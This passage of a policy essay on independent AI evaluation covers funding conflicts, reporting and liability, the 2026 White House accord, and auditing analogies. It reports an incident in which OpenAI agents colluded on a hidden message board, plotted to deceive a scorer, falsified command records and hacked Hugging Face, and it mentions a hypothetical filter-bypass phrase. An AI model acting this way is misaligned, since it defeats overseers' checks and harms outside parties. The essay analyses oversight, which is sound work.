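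Making the users pay, an obvious remedy, creates its own conflict of interest. An investor who already holds a bond wants its rating to stay high. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters favor the positions of investors who pay them, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated enough to scrutinize the rating. The bank with the customer-service agent would face a similar conflict. It wants accurate results before it signs, but a year later, after reorganizing its call center around the agent, it would much prefer favorable ones.

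### Who pays the evaluators

METR doesn't charge the developers it assesses. It says it relies on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies. Its backers include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* adds that METR cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

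METR's rule on donations used to be less strict. A METR fundraising post under the name elizabethbarnes said the organization was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The post conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

Refusing fees removes the most obvious part of *V*, but not all of it. Developers give METR free tokens, the units of text in which they sell the use of their models, and METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are the developers' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. A developer could stop supplying them. It could also stop inviting METR in, which would probably hurt METR more, because METR needs access to frontier developers to evaluate them,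 and donors presumably give partly because it has that access.

Donors have opinions about AI too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. A donor with that view might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. The same critics complain that the evaluators are too close to the AI companies, which would favor reassuring reports. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, since an evaluator could be too gloomy about AI in general and too lenient with a particular developer whose staff share its worries.

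Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks its clients for a fair market price. It does so because it wants to build an evaluation industry like other, established industries, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The policy rules out pay that depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from the organizations Apollo evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in one of those organizations from working on its evaluation.

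These rules are sensible and deal with the crudest forms of the problem. A ban on pay that depends on the result stops a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but not from hiring someone else next year, which is the *q* × *V* term in the model. On the other hand, charging clients lets an evaluator grow with demand instead of with philanthropy, and an evaluator with many paying clients is less afraid of losing one. Apollo showed that it can deliver bad news when it told Anthropic in 2025 not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4.

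Developers' money may soon outweigh donors' anyway, given how much Anthropic alone plans to invest in evaluation.

### Influence without a fee

An evaluator can please a client without writing anything false by agreeing to a narrow scope. Because every sentence in the report is true, the evaluator has almost no chance of being exposed. Even an evaluator who would never fake a result might willingly accept such terms, perhaps reasoning that some testing is better than none.

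An auditor that also sells advice to the company it audits has more to lose by displeasing it. If a firm earns $1 million a year from auditing a developer and $9 million from consulting for it, an unwelcome audit puts all $10 million at risk. The firm may also end up auditing its own work. Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts restrict what else auditors and rating agencies may sell to the companies they examine. AI testers freely combine the two roles. Goodfire, for example, helps OpenAI's researchers as an embedded assessor. There is nothing wrong with that help, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge later how well it had worked.

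An evaluator that takes no fees from a developer can still be influenced if its staff hope to work there. A nonprofit researcher who earns $200,000, and might earn $600,000 at the developer, has a personal reason to want to be liked there. Citing METR's own disclosures, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one of the evaluators in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, because the question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. The checklist comes from AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations.

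Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of the journal *PNAS*, which treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under a rule like that, METR would also have had to list a researcher who had left OpenAI before working on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others. One reason to tell readers about a past job is that it's hard to say which way it would bias someone. A former employee may still like the company and own its shares, or may have left because they think it is reckless.

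A minority shareholder can also influence a tester, even when it isn't the company being tested. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied the decade from 2001, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these two investors had important holdings. The difference was greater when the holding was larger or the investor had kept it longer.

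Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement, and that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Unlike in the Moody's case, the worry here is that the tester may be too harsh, since a part-owner might welcome a critical report on its rival. American heart specialists address this kind of conflict when they write treatment guidelines by letting a panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. OpenAI has also reportedly considered buying Goodfire outright, and a tester's owners might hesitate to offend a potential buyer that could make them rich.

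Friendship is the hardest influence to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candor but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might well have to do the same if held to that standard. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, an evaluator may bias a report without intending to.

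The testers' funders also have ties to the AI companies. Gyges points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient also funded the organization that METR split off from. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut that tie, although $10 million of its recent money came from a RAND program that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

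Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broader case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*: billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an oil-industry watchdog with similar ties. A relevant test from METR's own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

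METR and others in the field have answered some of these concerns. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Experience at a developer does matter, because someone who has never trained a large model will miss things that a former insider would spot. A rule that barred everyone with friends at a developer might leave nobody competent to do the work.

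The critics have shown that the ties exist, but not that they softened any METR report, and the assessment of Anthropic doesn't appear to favor the company. As Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, just when its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. METR also said that one of Anthropic's public statements had been less informative than it could have been. Still, one report that was awkward for Anthropic is weak evidence that METR is independent in general. Bak-Coleman's complaint is also partly about legitimacy, and a tester that outsiders have good reason to distrust is less useful to them even if all its findings are correct.

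Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, developers to hire evaluators on standard terms that prevent shopping for a lenient one, and people who move between the two to observe a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. (Many of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR and Apollo Research.) Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, and AI evaluators already do some of it. But it leaves *q*, *V* and *L* much as they were, and raises *d* only if someone can follow up on what is disclosed. In Gujarat, an engineer could recheck an audit by going back to the chimney, but a team that wanted to recheck METR's assessment of Anthropic would need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence it redacted.

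## Who must act when a test finds a serious problem

Suppose an evaluator with good access, a fixed fee and no ties to the developer is testing whether a new model will help with network intrusion. Ten days before release, a tester finds a short phrase that switches off the product's filter. With the phrase, the model fulfils 60 of 200 requests, and any criminal who found the phrase could get the same help. The evaluator reports all this accurately. Whether the report makes anyone safer depends on who must then act, and a system made only of contracts may not require anyone to act.

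### The path of a bad finding

The test report goes to whoever the contract names, probably a manager on the developer's safety team. The manager may not be obliged to take it further, and executives who hear about it can still go ahead. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

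The first missing duty is therefore to report an unresolved danger to somebody outside the company. Auditors of listed American companies have had a duty like this since 1995. If an auditor finds a probable illegal act that significantly affects the accounts, and management doesn't correct it, the auditor must tell the board. The board then has one business day to notify the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC, even if it resigns.

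The AI evaluator can't do this, because its contract probably makes everything it learns confidential. If it warned a hospital about the phrase, the developer could sue it for breach. A judge might refuse to enforce a confidentiality term that concealed a crime, but selling a model with a weak filter isn't generally a crime, so the evaluator would be taking a large legal risk. Congress removed that risk for company auditors by barring private lawsuits over what they write in these reports to the SEC.

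The evaluator usually has no duty to speak up either. American courts seldom hold people liable for failing to warn strangers of a danger they didn't create. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a psychologist that he meant to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Our evaluator knows only that a criminal might someday attack a network, and can't identify the criminal or the target.

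Suppose instead that the contract lets the evaluator publish, subject to the kind of redactions that Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to make. Publishing the details now would give criminals the phrase. If the evaluator published only a vague warning, the developer could deny it just as vaguely, and readers couldn't tell which to believe. A regulator can receive the full details in confidence and act on them before the public knows anything. This is useful even if the regulator has no skilled testers of its own.

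Only the developer can delay the release. If a proper fix takes three weeks and the model would bring in $10 million a day, waiting could cost up to $210 million. Some developers do wait. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues report, and its chief executive said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But a company that halts a release voluntarily can resume it at any time, and a competitor with the same problem can still release its model. A regulator with the power to stop a release can make both companies wait.

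If the developer goes ahead, other buyers may not be told about the problem. A federal agency whose supplier has accepted the GSA clause should learn within seven days about a change that weakens the guardrails, but this filter was weak from the start, so the clause doesn't cover it. Our bank would have to rely on its own contract with its supplier, which may not know about the phrase either. American carmakers, by contrast, must report a safety defect to the federal road-safety regulator within five working days of identifying it, and must then notify the owners, who don't have to negotiate for the warning.

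Other developers also need to know about the problem, since a phrase that gets past one filter may get past another. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that in July 2026, OpenAI's announcement of an incident prompted Anthropic to go through its records, where it discovered similar break-ins by its own models from months earlier. Developers can agree to share such findings, but each would be giving useful information to its rivals and embarrassing itself. A regulator can require all developers to report problems, and can then warn the others without naming the developer that reported the problem.

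### When an outsider sues the developer

The developer releases the model, and a criminal finds the phrase and uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so it would probably sue for negligence. It would have to show which model the criminal used, that the developer owed it a duty of care, and that the criminal's decision to attack didn't relieve the developer of responsibility. American courts are much more willing to compensate people who have no contract with the defendant for injury and property damage than for lost money alone, so a patient harmed during the shutdown would have a stronger claim than the hospital would for income lost to two weeks of canceled appointments.

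The evaluator's report could be the best evidence in the case. A court can usually order a developer to hand over its records, and the developer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable if those records showed it knew about the phrase ten days before release. So a bad finding can have legal force even if no regulator sees it, which is a point in favor of relying on private testing and ordinary courts.

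But the same threat also gives developers a reason not to test, since a test they never commission leaves no report in their files. A developer could also hire the evaluator through its lawyers and argue that the report is privileged, meaning the other side can't demand to see it. Companies often do this after a data breach, though judges have sometimes made them hand over the report anyway. A legal duty to test would at least remove the option of not testing.

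### When an outsider sues the tester

A careless evaluator might try 20 requests instead of 200, miss the problem and report that the filter works. Accounting law has long dealt with the question of whether outsiders can sue over this kind of carelessness.

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Company certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies for Stern to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and had falsified its books. A finance company called Ultramares relied on the certificate to lend Stern money, lost the money when Stern went bankrupt, and sued the accountants. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence.

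New York's highest court threw out that award in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that the accountants might have been careless, but feared that a single slip would expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." The court therefore held that accountants owed a duty of care to their client but not to every lender who might see the balance sheet. They could still be liable to lenders for fraud, which a jury could infer from an audit so poor that the accountants could not have believed their own certificate.

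Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo had ruled against a firm of weighers hired by a seller of beans. The weighers had sent a copy of their certificate to the buyer, who paid too much because the weight was wrong. They were liable because they knew exactly who would rely on the certificate and for what purpose. Most of the later law is about where to draw the line between *Glanzer* and *Ultramares*.

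New York still limits liability to outsiders in much the same position as the bean buyer. Since a 1985 decision, an outsider suing accountants there has had to show that they knew the report's particular purpose, knew that this outsider would rely on it, and did something that linked them to the outsider, such as sending a copy directly. Most other states follow a somewhat broader rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often adopt. Under that rule, a careless professional is liable to a limited group whom the professional intends to guide, or knows the client intends to guide, even without knowing their names. California adopted it in 1992. New Jersey's courts went further in 1983 and allowed claims from anyone whose reliance was foreseeable, but the state's legislature narrowed the rule in 1995.

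Courts have not settled how this applies to AI evaluators. If the developer told the evaluator that the report was meant to persuade three named banks, those banks could probably sue the evaluator in most states. If the developer instead posted the report on its public website, a bank that found it there and sued would probably lose, as Ultramares did. An evaluator can try to limit its liability by stating in the report that only the client may rely on it.

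These rules do little for the hospital, which never read the report, because they protect people who lost money by trusting a statement. For physical harm, the *Restatement* has a separate rule covering anyone who takes on a task that protects third parties and does it carelessly. An injured outsider can recover if the carelessness increased the danger, if the careless party had taken over a duty its client owed to the outsider, or if the client or the outsider relied on the work. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a federal court in Delaware applied this rule and let a claim proceed against UL, which had approved the design of an extinguisher that exploded.

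The injured patient's best argument is probably that the developer relied on the evaluator. If the developer skipped its own intrusion tests because the evaluator was doing them, and would have held the model back after a bad result, the evaluator's carelessness arguably led to the release. The argument fails if the developer would have released the model anyway. The evaluator would also argue that it only failed to notice an existing danger and that a criminal then caused the injury, whereas the extinguisher exploded without anyone else's involvement.

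Even a successful claim might not recover much money, because a small evaluator may have too few assets to pay a judgment. Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability is also serious here. A developer has millions of customers, and an evaluator that faced unlimited claims from them and from strangers might sensibly refuse the work and leave it to firms with few assets to lose.

A statute can extend an auditor's liability to more people. Under the *Restatement*, someone with a public duty to supply information is liable to everyone whose dealings the duty is meant to protect, not just to a known few. A legislature that required AI audits could use that rule, or write its own that covers bystanders, requires insurance and caps damages. Private parties can't do this by contract, because bystanders don't sign it.

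If the evaluator reported the phrase to the developer and the developer suppressed the report, nobody has much of a claim against the evaluator. It did its work carefully and generally had no duty to warn anyone else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI could hardly have hidden what its models did in July 2026, because the security team at Hugging Face, the victim, spotted suspicious activity. OpenAI says it did too.

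The trouble arose in a test that began on July 7, in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some worked out that they could leave messages for one another there. On July 8 one of them set up the message board that most of the others came to use. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

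Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They held back because they thought the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents cooperated for days on ways to deceive it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others learned to falsify the record of which commands they had run, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR examined.

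The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there that contained clues about the scoring. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it discovered that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server release unrelated data. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own code on the company's servers, and the agents began to spread through its systems. About 700 agents took part. They recognized that the attack was outside their task but reasoned that it would help their "peers". At least one refused after concluding that the activity was malicious. Many of the runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access on July 13.

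The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

On July 29 OpenAI and METR agreed on an independent investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent two days at OpenAI. Their first draft noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions, with their full written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available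 to its own researchers either.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how this behavior had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded earlier and later events. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13.

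Both reports came out on August 26. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in its report. The investigators quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

The public learned a good deal from this. According to early accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR found that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, and that many had already concluded their tasks had no answer. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have stopped them. METR also documented agents cooperating on a scale that readers would have found hard to believe from a company's summary.

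But after an accident, a regulator would most need to know why the safeguards failed and whether the repairs will work, and those are the excluded subjects. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements, but they answer to OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now watches its agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely during training. METR had no mandate to check whether the closer monitoring is enough, and its agreement did not require OpenAI to take any of these steps.

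METR also acknowledges that its concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgments while drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Although METR was unpaid, it felt some of the pressure that a fee creates, because it needed developers to invite it again.

A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and a law requiring such investigations once an incident is serious enough. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates plane crashes, can demand records and choose its own questions,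 and airlines and manufacturers can't veto its reports. The comparison is fair as far as legal powers go, but OpenAI had outsiders on its premises within about three weeks of the attack, while its own investigation was still going on, and METR credits it with handing over more data than it had first agreed to.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found out. This claim is a little too strong for OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face could have gone public on its own. It fits Anthropic's case better, since nobody noticed those break-ins when they happened.

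METR proposes that companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly violate the intentions of developers and users, and that the most serious cases get a deeper investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI has a framework for reporting incidents, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it, and it doesn't bind anyone else.

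### The White House accord

Two months after the attack, the US government responded to this and other incidents with a promise instead of a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Elon Musk (xAI, part of SpaceX). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

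The companies accepted four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3.

| Step in the accord | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behavior, including whether they hack systems "in unintended ways" | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
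| An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and names no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding."

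If the developer in our example had signed, the evaluator's report about the phrase would go to a board committee instead of stopping with a manager. That would be an improvement, but none of the four steps sends the report outside the company or gives the auditor a say over the release. The committee might also have little independence. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who would sit on it.

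The auditor's task is also narrower than it may sound. To check whether controls work "as intended", an auditor needs to know what the company intended, and each company will write its own minimum standards. A developer whose standard required testing 20 intrusion requests could pass the audit by testing 20. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's December statement, which says the auditor will "monitor model safety". That would be a much larger job, and it isn't clear which of the two the companies will hire an auditor to do.

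Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, calls the accord encouraging but sees a critical gap: the signatories promised independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring either a firm that helped design the controls or an unconnected firm with full access. Desai is right, and the evidence on who pays the tester suggests that the gap matters a great deal.

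Supporters see the accord as a sensible balance. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it leaves room for innovation, including in making models safer. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord also took effect at once, while a statute might have taken years, and it covers companies that disagree sharply about how dangerous their products are.

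Other laws may give the accord more legal force than its critics assume. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who make no effort to oversee a central safety risk or who ignore clear warnings about one. Delaware's supreme court let such a case proceed in 2019 against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. A director who reads an alarming audit and does nothing might face a similar lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include one that advertised an audit it never commissioned. But the shareholders would be suing over the company's losses, and neither their lawsuit nor the commission's action would compensate the hospital.

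Other experts doubt that self-policing can work at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies were also already taking some of the promised steps, or had promised them before. Anthropic, for instance, could perhaps meet the third step through METR, which was already due to start work inside the company.

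Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". The signatories conceded that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time", but they didn't say what should prompt that change.

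## Private inspection under public supervision in other industries

If Congress wrote the accord's external audits into law, private firms would inspect AI developers and a public body would supervise those firms. Other industries have worked this way for decades. The arrangement has a good record with household electrical goods, but it failed badly with an energy trader, an airliner and a breast implant.

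### Company accounts

Auditors check whether a listed company's accounts follow the accounting rules. They examine samples of transactions and give only reasonable assurance, but Brundage and colleagues note that much of the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud.

Enron, an energy trader, chose and paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest American accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron had become too risky a client. They kept Enron, noting that its fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, off Enron work after Enron complained about his objections.

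Both government agencies and professional organizations regulated auditors before Enron collapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). In practice, though, the big firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte gave the quality controls of Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review shortly after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had kept much of its debt out of its accounts by placing it in partnerships. At a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the chairman said that $70 billion in wealth had vanished and more than 4,000 employees had lost their jobs. Andersen gave up its US licenses in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but other firms had already bought most of Andersen's practices, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

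Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members the SEC appoints, to supervise the auditors. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish the results.

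PCAOB inspectors choose audits mainly by risk and count an audit as deficient if the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on KPMG. The firm-by-firm rates come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

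| Share of inspected audits found deficient | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

This could be a success for public rechecking. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest figures. If the four largest firms had kept improving at their earlier pace, their combined rate would have been 14% to 17%. He puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000.

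Kramer suspects that the supervisor has become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private. Kramer speculates that some firms might have had findings removed, because the four reports carried the same date last year but were spread over nine weeks this year. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties fell by half. Better auditors or a weaker inspector could explain these declines, and outsiders can't easily tell which when inspection results are the main measure of audit quality.

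The improvement is also uneven. The PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

### Electrical products

A testing laboratory checks whether a product could electrocute people, injure them in other ways or start a fire. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in 1894 with two employees, $350 of equipment and the support of two regional fire insurers' organizations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Insurers had to pay when buildings burned, so they wanted honest results. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* describes how UL kept failing some products for years. Electric irons, which went on sale in 1912, often started fires, and UL did not list one until 1926. In 1905 it also began inspecting factories to make sure that the fire extinguishers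 on sale were as good as the one it had tested.

Twenty-two years after UL's founding, manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' direct support. Manufacturers now choose and pay the laboratory, much as Enron chose and paid Andersen. This has worked better than Enron's arrangement partly because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one a faulty toaster would burn. UL also has far more clients than an evaluator of frontier AI could have. It made 97,915 product evaluations in 2005, so it could fail one manufacturer's kettle without much fear for its income. If it passed a bad kettle, another laboratory could repeat the test.

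The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, supervises the laboratories and requires a recognized laboratory to approve most electrical equipment used at work. Its rules once named particular laboratories, but OSHA's *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988) replaced the names with criteria that any laboratory could try to meet. The current rule, eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, requires a laboratory to be completely independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests. Recognition lasts five years, and the laboratory pays for OSHA's audits of its work.

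OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) adds that OSHA audits each laboratory every year, and that laboratories typically visit each factory two to four times a year. The agency was explaining why it had rejected the European Union's system, in which manufacturers can themselves declare many electrical products safe and the authorities check some of them after they go on sale. When authorities in 15 European countries examined 226 lamps, 72% failed at least one technical requirement, and nearly half of those had serious hazards. But the authorities had picked lamps partly because of earlier problems, so the failure rate is weak evidence about other products. OSHA found no valid data comparing injuries under the two systems. The case for independent laboratories therefore rests more on how they work than on proof that they prevent more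 injuries.

The laboratories and their supervisors have also failed at times. Reliance Electric (1980) announced that a company it had recently bought, Federal Pacific Electric, appeared to have used improper practices to obtain UL labels for most of its circuit breakers. A breaker that doesn't trip can let a wire overheat and start a fire. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) investigated for two years, then closed the case without deciding whether the breakers were safe. According to CPSC's *Commission Closes Investigation Of FPE Circuit Breakers* (1983), the necessary data would have cost several million dollars, and the agency's whole budget was $34 million. OSHA withdrew one laboratory's recognition in 2008, but in 2012 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the OSHA staff running this program were struggling with their workload.

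In September 2023, a New York City law began to require that electric bikes be certified to a private safety standard. UL already had a standard for the bikes' electrical systems, but many riders bought cheaper bikes without the certificate. A battery fire in one apartment can kill the neighbors, who had no say in the purchase. Deaths from lithium-ion battery fires fell from 18 in 2023 to 6 in 2024, according to the FDNY (2025), the city's fire department. The law may not explain the whole drop, since the numbers are small and the city also ran a safety campaign, as UL Standards & Engagement, which writes the standards, acknowledges in *Deaths from NYC E-Bike Fires Fell to One in 2025*. Still, deaths had been rising before the law, even though the private standard had existed for several years.

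### Aircraft

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft model, someone has to confirm that the design meets the safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to act on its behalf. Boeing, for example, selects and pays the employees who inspect its own designs, while the FAA supervises the arrangement.

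By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also cite internal surveys in which 39% of the employees authorized to do this work perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

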